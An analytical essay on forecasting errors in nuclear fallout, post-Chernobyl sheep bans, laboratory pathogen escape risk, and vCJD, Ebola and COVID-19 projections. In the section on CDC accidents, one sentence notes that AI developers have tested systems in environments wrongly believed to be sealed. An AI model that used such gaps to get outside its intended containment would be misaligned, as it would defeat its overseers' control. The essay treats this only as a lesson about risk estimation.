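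Marshallese accounts describe people who had to work out the danger for themselves. In Inkstick's *Forgotten Fallout*, Mina Titus, one of the last living survivors, recalls realising she should be afraid when the shock wave shattered the glass lanterns in her home. On Rongelap, a health practitioner named Jabwe closed the wells on his own initiative and told people not to drink the water.

*The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani 2025), a study funded by Greenpeace Germany, argues that fallout from the tests affected the whole country, so a count of 665 people would be far too low. Many Marshallese women have reported stillbirths and severe birth defects. Makhijani considers a link to fallout plausible but unproven, because nobody has studied it systematically.

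Makhijani also points to an older safety rule. After the first nuclear test in 1945, Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's chief of radiological safety, recommended that nobody test a bomb of similar size within 150 miles of inhabited places. Rongelap was within 150 miles of Bikini, and Bravo was hundreds of times more powerful than the 1945 test. Following Warren's crude rule would have protected Rongelap without anyone needing to understand how the cloud would behave, though the rule would not have covered Rongerik, at about 155 miles, or Utirik.

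The historical record is incomplete. Eisenbud (1994), who had directed the laboratory that monitored fallout on the islands, wrote that the hearing was the first time in forty years that anyone had asked him to record what he knew. Kunkle and Ristvet say that a 1994 review found no relevant documents that were still secret. But according to Mitchell's *The 80-year nuclear legacy in the Marshall Islands* (2026), the US government acknowledges that it has yet to process 40 to 80 million pages that may be relevant. Those pages could change what we know about officials' decisions. They are less likely to change the explanation of the fallout, because photographs of the cloud, particles collected on the islands and the ocean survey after Yankee support it.

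### How the task force missed the first signs

Eight hours after the explosion, a radiation monitor on Rongerik went above its maximum reading of 0.1 roentgens an hour. The task force had reason to doubt the reading because the monitor's operators had no training in radiation safety and monitors of this type had often broken down. A tracking aircraft also reported no radioactivity when commanders believed it was near Rongerik, but it had changed its route and never passed near the atoll. The same aircraft had found the main cloud about where it was forecast to be, which gave the task force another reason for doubt.

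That evening commanders requested survey flights, but their messages sat in the command ship's radio room for about 12 hours. The commanders learned how serious the fallout was at about 1 p.m. the next day. A ship began evacuating Rongelap at sunrise on 3 March, two days after the explosion. The evening before, radiation in the village was still 1.4 roentgens an hour, 14 times the maximum reading of the monitor on Rongerik.

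### Sheep restrictions in Britain after Chernobyl

In 1986 British officials had to estimate how long contamination would last. After the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto British hills 4,000 km away, where sheep were grazing. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, reports that the agriculture ministry found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in lamb from Cumbria, in north-west England. The limit was 1,000. (One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.)

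On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. Together with similar restrictions in Scotland and Northern Ireland, the ban affected 9,800 farms and more than 4 million sheep, according to Griffiths (2012), then the Welsh health minister.

The ministry chose three weeks because lambs get rid of caesium quickly, losing about half of it every 12 days. If a lamb starts with a concentration $C_0$ and eats no more caesium, its concentration after $t$ days is

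$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/12}$$

By this formula, lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram would fall to the limit in seven days, so three weeks was three times as long as those samples needed. Three weeks would have been enough even for lamb at about 3,400 becquerels per kilogram.

But the sheep kept eating caesium. Suppose grazing adds $a$ becquerels per kilogram of lamb each day. Then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = a - kC, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 2}{12} \approx 0.058 \text{ per day}$$

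The concentration now settles at $a/k$ instead of falling towards zero. If $a$ is 58, the lamb stays at the limit of 1,000 for as long as it grazes there, so no waiting period will bring it below the limit.

Officials had expected the soil to bind the caesium and keep it out of new grass. Their evidence came from lowland clay soils, but the hill soils were acidic and rich in organic matter, and plants could keep absorbing caesium from them for decades. Their calculations about the animals seem to have been sound. *Chernobyl radiocaesium in an upland sheep farm ecosystem* (Howard and Beresford, 1989) found that caesium in hill sheep declined once farmers brought them down to enclosed land. As with Bravo, the estimate had an ample margin on a known quantity but omitted the mechanism that made it wrong.

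On 10 July, with the three-week ban almost over, a member of parliament asked whether future lambs could also be affected. The agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, replied that his scientists were already doing extensive tests and would consider the question (Hansard, 1986). On 24 July, the government made the ban indefinite.

### How wrong the three-week estimate was

The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, 9,478 days after the first ban. The 21-day estimate was too low by a factor of about 450.

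This figure applies to the farms that stayed under restrictions longest. By August 1990, around 90% of the restricted farms in England and Wales had been released, so the error factor for a typical farm there was at most about 70 and may have been much smaller.

The end date also depended on policy. The Food Standards Agency (2012), which had taken over responsibility for food safety, concluded that the risk to consumers was very low and ended the controls on the remaining 335 farms. It had stopped using 1,000 becquerels per kilogram as the test of safety and instead estimated the radiation dose people would receive from eating the lamb. The most exposed consumers would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a reference level of 1. The restrictions might have ended years sooner if officials had adopted this test earlier, and might have lasted even longer under the old one.

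The contamination also faded more slowly as time went on. edie's *Chernobyl fall-out will affect Europe for far longer than expected* describes a 2000 study in *Nature*, which found that the time for caesium to fall by half in vegetation, water and young fish had risen from 1–4 years soon after the accident to 6–30 years. A tenfold fall would take about 3 to 13 years at the early rates and 20 to 100 years at the later ones. The researchers attributed the slowdown to soil, which can release caesium after binding it. Even a forecast based on several years of measurements from the right hills could therefore have greatly underestimated how long the contamination would last.

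The government could correct its mistake by extending the ban, but the task force could not undo Bravo's fallout. Farmers bore most of the cost of the ban. Hill farms did not have enough good pasture to keep lambs that should have gone to market, and selling those lambs was their only significant income of the year.

### Brian Wynne's study of the farmers

In the late 1980s the sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues interviewed sheep farmers in the restricted parts of Cumbria. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne argues that people's trust in scientific advice depends on their relationship with the institutions that give it, and on whether they feel it threatens their identity.

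According to Nisbet's summary of the interviews, the government scientists' certainty seemed false to farmers used to unpredictable conditions, and the scientists lost the farmers' trust by failing to admit mistakes. Some farmers suspected that the caesium had come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site or from a fire at Windscale in 1957. Officials could not easily refute this, because nobody had measured radioactivity in those hills before Chernobyl. *The science of the lambs* quotes a farmers' union representative who remarked, when a scientist admitted to not knowing something, that a new age of enlightenment might be beginning.

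Wynne's study is good evidence that officials overstated their certainty and did not understand what a ban would do to a hill farm. It is weaker evidence that farmers could have corrected the three-week estimate. They knew sheep, pasture and markets, but one Welsh farmer later recalled assuming the problem would be over in weeks or months. Officials needed someone who knew how caesium behaves in hill soils to correct the estimate. Even without that advice, they could have told farmers that the estimate relied on evidence from a different kind of soil.

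From 18 August 1986 the ministry relied on a scheme called Mark and Release, in which inspectors measured caesium in live sheep and put paint on those above the limit. Farmers could sell the marked sheep, but nobody could slaughter them until they had passed another test. In 1989 the ministry checked more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses and found none above the limit. The scheme did not depend on knowing how long the contamination would last. However, farmers had to give at least five days' notice of a sale and gather their sheep for testing, which left the animals in worse condition and reduced their value.

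## Estimates of the chance that a pathogen escapes a laboratory

People who estimate the chance that a pathogen will escape from a laboratory may never find out if they are wrong, because a laboratory can go decades without an escape by luck alone. Bravo's forecasters and Britain's agriculture ministry found out about their errors within days or weeks.

### Two estimates for a laboratory in Kansas

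In the 2000s the US government chose Manhattan, Kansas, as the site of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, a laboratory for studying dangerous livestock diseases such as foot-and-mouth. Kansas is a hub of the American livestock trade, so a pathogen that escaped there could spread to many other states. Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which was building the laboratory, to assess the risk, and withheld construction money until the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment.

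In 2010 DHS described the risk from the laboratory as extremely low compared with the risk of foot-and-mouth arriving from elsewhere. But it had not estimated the risk of arrival from elsewhere, or added up the laboratory's risk over its expected life of 50 years. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* did add it up, and reported that DHS's figures implied a nearly 70% chance that an escape would cause an infection outside the laboratory in that time, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

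Congress then ordered a revision. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) reports that DHS's new figure was about 0.11%.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | About 70% | About 0.11% |
| Equivalent chance per year | 2.4%, or 1 in 42 | 0.0022%, or 1 in 46,000 |
| Completeness of the design plans | 15% | 65% |
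| Most likely cause of an escape | Human error | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The two 50-year figures differ by a factor of about 640. This factor compares one estimate with another rather than with an outcome, so it is not an error factor. If the true chance were 10%, the first estimate would be 7 times too high and the second about 90 times too low.

Because the two estimates differ by a factor of 640, at least one must be off by a factor of roughly 25 (the square root of 640) or more, whatever the true chance is. The only exception would be if the planned laboratory became much safer between 2010 and 2012, because the true chance would then have been different for each estimate.

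The ratio between the yearly chances is larger, about 1,100, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, which holds down the 50-year ratio. The 70% is the chance of an escape that causes an outbreak, through either of the two most likely routes, while the 0.11% is the chance of an accidental release through any of 142 possible events. Not every release would cause an outbreak, so comparing the same kind of event would probably widen the gap.

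### Why the estimate fell

DHS attributed the lower figure to improvements in the design, operating plans and outbreak response plans. The new plans included back-up systems beyond the industry standard and containment areas that could withstand a tornado. The National Research Council considered the plans sound and agreed that they might explain some of the reduction, but it found questionable assumptions that had made the estimate artificially low.

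One of the changes was a new rule about protective equipment. According to the National Research Council, a scenario in which workers wore no respirators had contributed about half of the 70%. In 2012 DHS assumed that workers would always wear respirators around infected animals. The reviewers suspected that DHS adopted the rule because of the 2010 result, and noted that other foot-and-mouth laboratories did not have it. But even eliminating that scenario would only halve the yearly chance, which leaves a factor of more than 500 to explain.

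DHS's view of human error changed much more. In 2010 both DHS and the reviewers thought human error was the most likely cause of an escape. In 2012 DHS concluded that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times as likely to cause a release as everyday operations. That left everyday operations with about a twenty-first of the total risk, or roughly 1 in a million per year. In 2010 everyday operations had accounted for all of the 2.4%, so DHS had cut its estimate of this part of the risk by a factor of about 23,000.

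The reviewers saw little justification for such a large cut. DHS's rates of human error did not seem to come from published research or experience. For at least one route, DHS had assumed that the laboratory's workers would make mistakes several times less often than similarly skilled workers in similar places.

Small errors can compound in this kind of calculation because the assessor multiplies the chance of an accident by the chance that each safeguard fails. If six of those numbers are each too low by a factor of three, the result is too low by a factor of 729. The reviewers found that DHS had sometimes picked the lowest available value, although it called its values conservative.

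DHS also assumed that the events in its calculation were independent. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million times. But if one in ten of the first safeguard's failures has a cause that also disables the second, they fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often. In 2007, for example, the main and back-up power systems both failed at a new government laboratory in Atlanta, before anyone had started working with pathogens there.

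Some of DHS's mistakes made the estimate too high. The reviewers thought DHS had used the wrong kind of ground shaking for a low building, which inflated the earthquake hazard by perhaps a factor of 20, and had ignored the building's strength, which may have inflated the chance of a release by several orders of magnitude. Correcting only these mistakes would have lowered the total and made it harder to believe, because the reviewers already considered DHS's risk estimates too small to be consistent with experience of most complex industrial systems.

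DHS's 2010 assessment also left out some of the routine work in the animal rooms, the veterinary clinics next door and a nearby football stadium. Its outbreak model covered only seven states and assumed that officials could cull between 120 and 720 herds a day. The reviewers concluded that the true risk could well be significantly higher than the 70% they had derived. The Council therefore considered both estimates likely to be too low, although they were far apart, and it never gave an estimate of its own.

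### What the laboratory's record could show

There is no outcome yet to compare with either estimate. DHS had planned for research to begin in October 2020, but a federal inspector general reported in July 2026 that the laboratory still could not do the work it was designed for (Chilson 2026, *Manhattan's $1.25 billion animal disease research facility not fully operational, report says*). It has to fix problems with the building before it can study live foot-and-mouth virus.

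The inspector general also found that DHS had not configured the building properly. The Department of Agriculture took it over without a complete report on whether its systems worked, and has had to spend $75.8 million to fix it. It wasn't safe to assume that the laboratory's construction, equipment and staff would match the plans, and the reviewers had warned in 2012 that DHS's estimate would apply only if they did.

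Once the work starts, the 2012 estimate will be much easier to refute than the 2010 one. By the 2012 estimate, the chance of an escape in the first ten years is only about 1 in 4,600, so a single escape in that time would be strong evidence against it. Even 50 years without an escape would be only weak evidence that the 2010 estimate was too high, because that estimate implies a 30% chance of such a record.

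### The dispute over influenza research

In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza or two other respiratory viruses more transmissible or more harmful. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated the risk of such research on influenza.

One estimate used US accident records. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of protection, reported four worker infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Simple models put the chance that one infected worker would start a global epidemic at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gave a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year of causing a pandemic. The expected toll was between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.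 The range is so wide mostly because nobody knew how deadly an escaped virus would be.

Ron Fouchier does such research at Erasmus MC, a medical centre in Rotterdam. He replied in a 2015 paper, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, that these figures ignored his laboratory's safeguards. He estimated that a worker there would become infected less than once in a million years, and would pass the infection on less than once in 33 billion years. He called the risk negligible because the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

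Fouchier's estimate of the chance of an infection is about 2,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and his estimate of the chance that an infection then spreads is 20,000 times lower. Multiplied together, these differences make a gap of about 40 million-fold. The table breaks this gap down by his assumptions and includes the objections Lipsitch and Inglesby raise in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

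| Fouchier's assumption | Lowers the estimate by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, per person with access | 14 | No evidence that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
| His laboratory has extra safeguards | 10 | Some allowance is fair, but the number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination prevents infections | 3 | The accident records already reflect vaccination for many pathogens |
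| Prompt drug treatment prevents infections | 5 | The records already reflect treatment too |
| Vaccinated and treated workers are less infectious | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, and only if someone notices the infection |
| Workers go into quarantine after an exposure | 100 | No data, and again someone has to notice |
| The virus spreads less easily between people | 2 | Contradicts earlier statements about the research |

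The first factor has two parts. Fouchier replaced the four reported infections with "less than one" because none of them involved a virus. He also calculated the risk per person, and ten people had access to his laboratory, compared with about 34 at the average laboratory in the records.

It is a mistake to treat zero infections as less than one. If the chance of an infection is $p$ per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing none in $n$ laboratory-years is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of $p$ that the record can't rule out with 95% confidence:

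$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 2,044 laboratory-years, the limit is about 0.15%, close to Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.2%. The real limit is higher because many of those laboratory-years were spent on bacteria or at other biosafety levels. The absence of viral infections is therefore weak evidence that virus laboratories are safer. Four infections are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%.

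Fouchier's two factors of 100 make the largest difference, and both depend on someone noticing the infection in time. If one infected worker in a thousand went unnoticed and got neither drugs nor quarantine, these rare cases alone would raise the chance of onward spread to several times Fouchier's figure. When an estimate is this low, the unusual accidents it omits can easily matter more than the ones it includes, as Ord and colleagues warned.

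Lipsitch and Inglesby give three examples of such accidents, all at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In each, staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated, and the first laboratory's safeguards could not protect people in the next one. AI developers have made a similar mistake by running tests in environments they wrongly believed were sealed.

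Fouchier still has a point that a laboratory with better equipment and more training than most should have fewer infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that an assessment should allow for this, and they acknowledged from the start that their figures might be too high for laboratories with extra protection. But it is hard to know how much to allow. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, challenged Fouchier's estimate of one in a million per laboratory-year by comparing it with a figure of 2 in 1,000 from CDC statistics. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, answered that Klotz had not explained how to adjust the numbers for the safeguards.

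That is fair, but Fouchier had no data for his own adjustment either. He wrote that nobody knew exactly how well each measure works, and that he was assuming a factor of at least 10. He also noted that a decade of similar influenza studies had passed without a recorded infection. If ten laboratories had worked for that whole decade, their clean record would show only that the rate was probably below 3% per laboratory-year. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million laboratory-years without an infection.

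A later and more detailed assessment was closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Gryphon was less pessimistic than Lipsitch and Inglesby, since its highest figure for the whole country matches their highest for one laboratory. But even if a hundred laboratories shared the risk equally, Gryphon's lowest figure per laboratory would be thousands of times Fouchier's highest.

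### Counts of laboratory infections

All these estimates depend on how many infections laboratories record. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories handling the pathogens and toxins that US law controls most strictly reported 11 infections to the CDC, including the four at biosafety level 3. About 10,000 people a year had access to these laboratories, so the four infections amount to about one a year for every 17,500 people with access.

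Lipsitch and Inglesby note that the level 3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. That is about one for every 100 years of full-time work, more than 150 times the first rate. Much of the difference probably arises because the first rate counts every year that someone had permission to enter a laboratory, even if they rarely went in. The two records also cover different periods and followed different reporting rules.

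Both counts are probably too low. Lipsitch and Inglesby say that under-reporting is the norm worldwide, because many high-containment laboratories don't routinely test their workers' blood for signs of past infection, and many countries have poor reporting systems or none. They add that an earlier review had singled out the Netherlands, where Fouchier works, for inadequate reporting. Investigators could not find a direct cause for most recorded infections, which suggests that many of the accidents behind them went unnoticed. Counts of infections also leave out dangerous exposures that infected no one.

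Nobody knows how many cases go unreported, so there is no known correction factor for the counts. But under-reporting affects the two sides of the influenza dispute differently. Lipsitch and Inglesby presented 0.2% as a minimum, and missing reports would raise it. Fouchier presented his figure as an upper limit, but it relies on the records showing no viral infections, so even one unreported infection would undermine it.

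### SARS in 2003 and 2004

The respiratory disease SARS spread to many countries in 2003 before health authorities contained it. Within a year, the virus had infected workers at laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The workers in Singapore and Taiwan did not infect anyone else. In Beijing the virus spread from a researcher to relatives and hospital contacts. Nine people fell ill in that outbreak, and the researcher's mother died.

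These infections suggest that the US average can be too low for some laboratories. At 0.2% per laboratory-year, the expected number of affected laboratories in about eight months would reach three only if more than 2,000 laboratories were working with the virus, and there were probably far fewer. However, people remember this cluster because it was unusual, so it is a poor basis for a general rate.

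The Beijing outbreak is also relevant to Fouchier's assumption about quarantine, because the authorities recognised the infection too late to stop the first transmissions. It doesn't test his assumptions about vaccines and drugs, because SARS had no approved vaccine or proven treatment. The three incidents give some support to his view that infected workers rarely start epidemics, since only one led to further cases and the authorities contained it.

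### Foot-and-mouth at Pirbright in 2007

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where a government institute and a vaccine company worked with the virus on the same site. Investigators traced the outbreak to that site and concluded that the virus had probably escaped through damaged, leaking drains.

The Pirbright escape is the closest real event to the one DHS was trying to predict. Suppose that 20 such laboratories around the world had each run for 50 years, or 1,000 laboratory-years in all. At DHS's 2012 rate, the chance of even one escape would have been about 2%. At the 2010 rate, there would have been about 24 escapes. One well-known escape is therefore hard to reconcile with the 2012 rate, if that rate applies to all these laboratories. The 2010 rate would require many more escapes that are less well known or went unrecorded.

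The Kansas laboratory would age over 50 years, even if it started out newer and better than Pirbright, as DHS could reasonably argue. The reviewers thought its design was sound. In its 2012 calculation, however, DHS assumed that each safeguard either worked perfectly or did not work at all. The National Research Council objected that equipment can also become less effective without anyone registering a failure. Drains that leak while still in use are an example, and DHS left such failures out of its estimate five years after the Pirbright leak.

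## Forecasts of how far and how fast epidemics would spread

Epidemic forecasters, unlike people who estimate laboratory risks, can usually find out within weeks or months how wrong they were. But *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* notes that researchers rarely check how accurate an outbreak forecast was. Of the forecasts they have checked, some were far too high and others too low.

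### Variant CJD in Britain

In 1996 scientists linked a new and fatal brain disease, variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), to beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Anyone who had eaten beef in Britain in the 1980s might have caught it. In 2000 epidemiologists estimated that vCJD would eventually kill between 63 and 136,000 people in Britain. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) counts 178 British cases, and the last known patient died in 2016.

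Roy Anderson, one of the forecasters, told Prospect that they had not known how infectious the beef was or how long the disease took to appear. The second unknown was enough to produce an enormous range. Roberts and colleagues now estimate that symptoms take 12 years to appear on average. If every victim caught vCJD in 1989, when exposure peaked, the spread they fitted around that average implies that about 42% would have fallen ill within 11 years. *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, by Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, gives figures that imply 84 deaths by the end of 2000. The total would then be about 200. But if the average were 30 years, with the same relative spread, only about one victim in 4,000 would have fallen ill by then. The same 84 deaths would imply more than 300,000 victims, although many would die of something else first.

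The outcome was inside the forecast range, but the upper end was about 2,200 times the lower end, so the range was little help to anyone planning hospital care. The lower end was out of date within the year, and the upper end was about 760 times the eventual number.

The range narrowed once deaths began to fall. Ghani and colleagues report that the upper 95% limit for future deaths fell from about 50,000 using data up to the end of 2000 to 7,000 using data up to the end of 2001 and 540 using data up to the end of 2002. Their best estimate in 2003 was 40 more deaths from eating beef among people with the susceptible genetic type, who make up about 40% of the population. There have been about 53, so the estimate was too low by a factor of only 1.3. *Epidemiological evidence of higher susceptibility to vCJD in the young* predicted 172 cases in total, which was also close.

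A later forecast, by Garske and Ghani (2010) in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, was much less accurate. They expected a long tail of cases in people with other genetic types and in people who had received infected blood. Roberts and colleagues give the median forecast from that year as 390 future cases, with a 95% range of 84 to 3,000. Only about seven have appeared since, and Roberts and colleagues expect about three more. If they are right, the 2010 median was about 40 times too high, and the total will be far below the 95% range.

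The high end of the 2010 forecast depended on many people carrying the infection without symptoms and passing it on. Surveys of removed appendixes seemed to support this, since about 1 in 2,000 to 4,000 contained the abnormal protein found in vCJD. In a population of 60 million, that would mean 15,000 to 30,000 carriers. But researchers also found the protein in appendixes from before 1980, when nobody had yet documented BSE, and in people born after the food controls of 1996. A positive sample may therefore not mean that someone will fall ill or infect others. Assuming that it did was a model error that made the forecast too high.

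Public reaction to the forecasts can't explain the low number of deaths, because people had eaten most of the infected beef years earlier. Even the main safeguard for blood, removing white cells from donations, dates from 1999.

### Ebola in 2014

By the end of August 2014, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 3,685 cases of Ebola. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, which the CDC published on 26 September, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would report 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nobody intervened further or changed their behaviour. They estimated that the true number of cases was 2.5 times the reported number, which raised the total to 1.4 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) put this multiple at two to four, according to *What Factors Might Have Led to the Emergence of Ebola*.

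The projection of 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by late January was too high by a factor of at least 28. CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015) lists 22,092 cases in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea by 25 January. At least 2,569 of those were in Guinea, which leaves at most about 19,500 in the other two countries. Comparing the projection of 1.4 million with the roughly 28,600 cases reported over the whole epidemic gives a factor of 49, but that comparison is less fair because only the 1.4 million was corrected for unreported cases. The 28,600 also includes Guinea and cases after January.

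The table shows how the error grew. The projected figure for November is interpolated from the projection's growth rate, and the reported figure comes from CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014).

| Place and date | Time since last data | Projected cases | Reported cases | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 9 September | 11 days | 2,618 | 2,407 | 1.1 too high |
| Sierra Leone, 13 September | 16 days | 1,505 | 1,620 | 1.1 too low |
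| Both, 11 November | 11 weeks | 35,000–40,000 | 12,464 | About 3 too high |
| Both, 20 January | 21 weeks | 550,000 | At most 19,500 | At least 28 too high |

Looking at the two countries separately helps show how much of the gap was due to the response. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that cases in Sierra Leone were doubling every 30 to 40 days, which would have led to between 4,100 and 5,300 cases by 11 November. The country reported 5,586. They estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days, which would have led to between 26,000 and 42,000 cases by the same date, but the country reported 6,878. Liberia accounted for nearly all of the 550,000 projected cases, and correcting for unreported cases raised its projected total to about 30% of the population.

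New cases in Liberia peaked in the week of 14 to 20 September, before the CDC published its projection and before most foreign aid arrived, so neither can explain why growth stopped. Poor record-keeping could have created a false peak, but Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases*, checked treatment-unit admissions and laboratory tests in the county around the capital and also found signs of a decline. Liberians may well have changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. If so, the CDC's projection depended on a condition that no longer held by the time it was published. Meltzer and colleagues had warned that this could happen, and that it might be better to project no more than about three months ahead.

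Forecasts that did allow for a response were often too high as well. In one CDC scenario, officials began expanding treatment on 23 September, and reported cases still peaked at 1,335 a day. The real peak was at most about 150 a day, even with the two countries' separate peaks added together. The comparison is imperfect because Liberia isolated patients sooner than the scenario assumed. But *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) cites an analysis of published Ebola forecasts in which four of seven best-case scenarios predicted too many deaths.

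Some evidence suggests that the response greatly reduced the number of cases. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, report an estimate that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October. Adding those to the cases Liberia reported would bring the total close to the projection for the end of October. But any estimate of prevented cases depends on an assumption about how fast the disease would otherwise have spread, which is the point in dispute.

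So nobody can say exactly how much of the factor of 28 came from forecasting error and how much from the response. The response probably made the epidemic shrink faster, but extending Liberia's August growth rate for five months was a mistake regardless of what ended that growth.

Forecasters also had reason to be less sure of the growth rate than they seemed. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compared estimates of how many people each patient infected, and found that their ranges were about 85% narrower when modellers used running totals of cases than when they used separate counts, such as weekly ones. Each running total includes all the earlier cases, so a series of them looks smooth and seems to hold more independent evidence than it does. In mid-October, Drake, Kaul and colleagues (2015), in *Ebola Cases and Health System Demand in Liberia*, could not tell whether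 hospitalizing even 99% of patients would contain the epidemic, but data from October and November greatly narrowed the range of possible outcomes.

### What overestimates cost

The high Ebola projection, along with other evidence, helped American officials argue for a rapid increase in aid, and by March 2015 ten countries had given about $2.2 billion. In their review, Meltzer and colleagues describe the early figures as a worst-case scenario that the international response helped to avert. Some of the aid would not have been needed if the forecasters had known that Liberia's cases were about to fall. But the CDC estimated that each month of delay would roughly triple the daily number of cases at the peak.

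The precautions against vCJD had drawbacks that lasted much longer, and some affected patients. Ingham (2003) refers to the "astronomical bill" for the scare. Hospitals adopted single-use instruments for operations such as removing tonsils, and Roberts and colleagues note that reusable ones might have been safer. Britain stopped making medicines from its own donors' plasma, which contains antibodies that patients need, and did not fully lift the ban until 2023. The United States turned away blood donors who had spent time in Britain.

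Some of these precautions were justified. Three British patients developed vCJD from blood transfusions, and no known infection has come from blood given since the removal of white cells began. Roberts and colleagues want to keep that measure, which has other benefits, and reconsider the single-use instruments. They also suggest reviewing such rules periodically, which seems sensible given that one forecast's upper limit fell from 50,000 to 540 in two years.

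### Expert surveys during COVID-19

Forecasters erred in the other direction early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 surveys of infectious-disease modellers in the United States between February and May 2020. Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in each survey. McAndrew and Reich turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution and averaged the distributions with equal weight.

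In each survey, experts predicted the number of reported cases at the end of the week. The median of the combined forecast was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys but showed little bias after that. The combined 90% ranges contained the outcome all 13 times. McAndrew and Reich suspect that the ranges were too wide, but perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would contain all 13 outcomes about a quarter of the time.

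The experts also predicted in five surveys how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. Their combined medians ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000. The actual count was 336,802, so the medians were too low by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. All five uncertainty ranges included that number, but they were wide, and one extended to 1.7 million. A computational model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths, which was too low by a factor of 4.2.

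This record looks less impressive with narrower ranges. Recchia and colleagues point out that in the mid-March survey, the upper limit of the experts' combined 80% range for cases on 22 March was 24,180, but the count was 33,404. The upper limit for 29 March was 81,500, but the count was 139,061.

The experts' largest error was in estimating total infections, which nobody could observe directly, and it was probably much larger than their error on reported cases. They thought testing was detecting 6% to 16% of infections. Later reconstructions suggest that there were 100 to 1,000 times as many infections in early March as experts and modellers estimated at the time, though these reconstructions are also uncertain.

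In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for four predictions. For each one, people gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The table shows the experts' results.

| By the end of 2020 | Median estimate | Outcome | Median error factor | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 75,346 | 2.5 | 36% |
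| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 6.4 million | 3.2 | 40% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 4.55 | 2.0 | 42% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 2.0 | 57% |

The experts' ranges were too narrow on every question, as is common in studies of expert judgement. The public did worse, with 8% to 20% of their ranges containing the outcome. The experts' median estimate was too high for the worldwide death rate and too low for the other three quantities, so their errors were not all optimistic.

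The survey may make experts look somewhat worse than they are. Recchia and colleagues recruited them through social media. Nearly half were statisticians, and only 19 were epidemiologists. The experts gave their best estimates before their ranges, which tends to keep ranges narrow. Only the first outcome is a direct count, and the other three rely on later estimates of the death rate. The four questions also overlap, so an expert who misjudged how far the virus would spread would probably miss more than one.

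McAndrew and Reich's ranges did better partly because they combined the forecasts of several experts. If one expert predicts 10,000 to 20,000 deaths and another predicts 30,000 to 40,000, averaging their distributions gives a range that covers most of both. Disagreement between experts widens the combined range, even when each expert's own range is too narrow.

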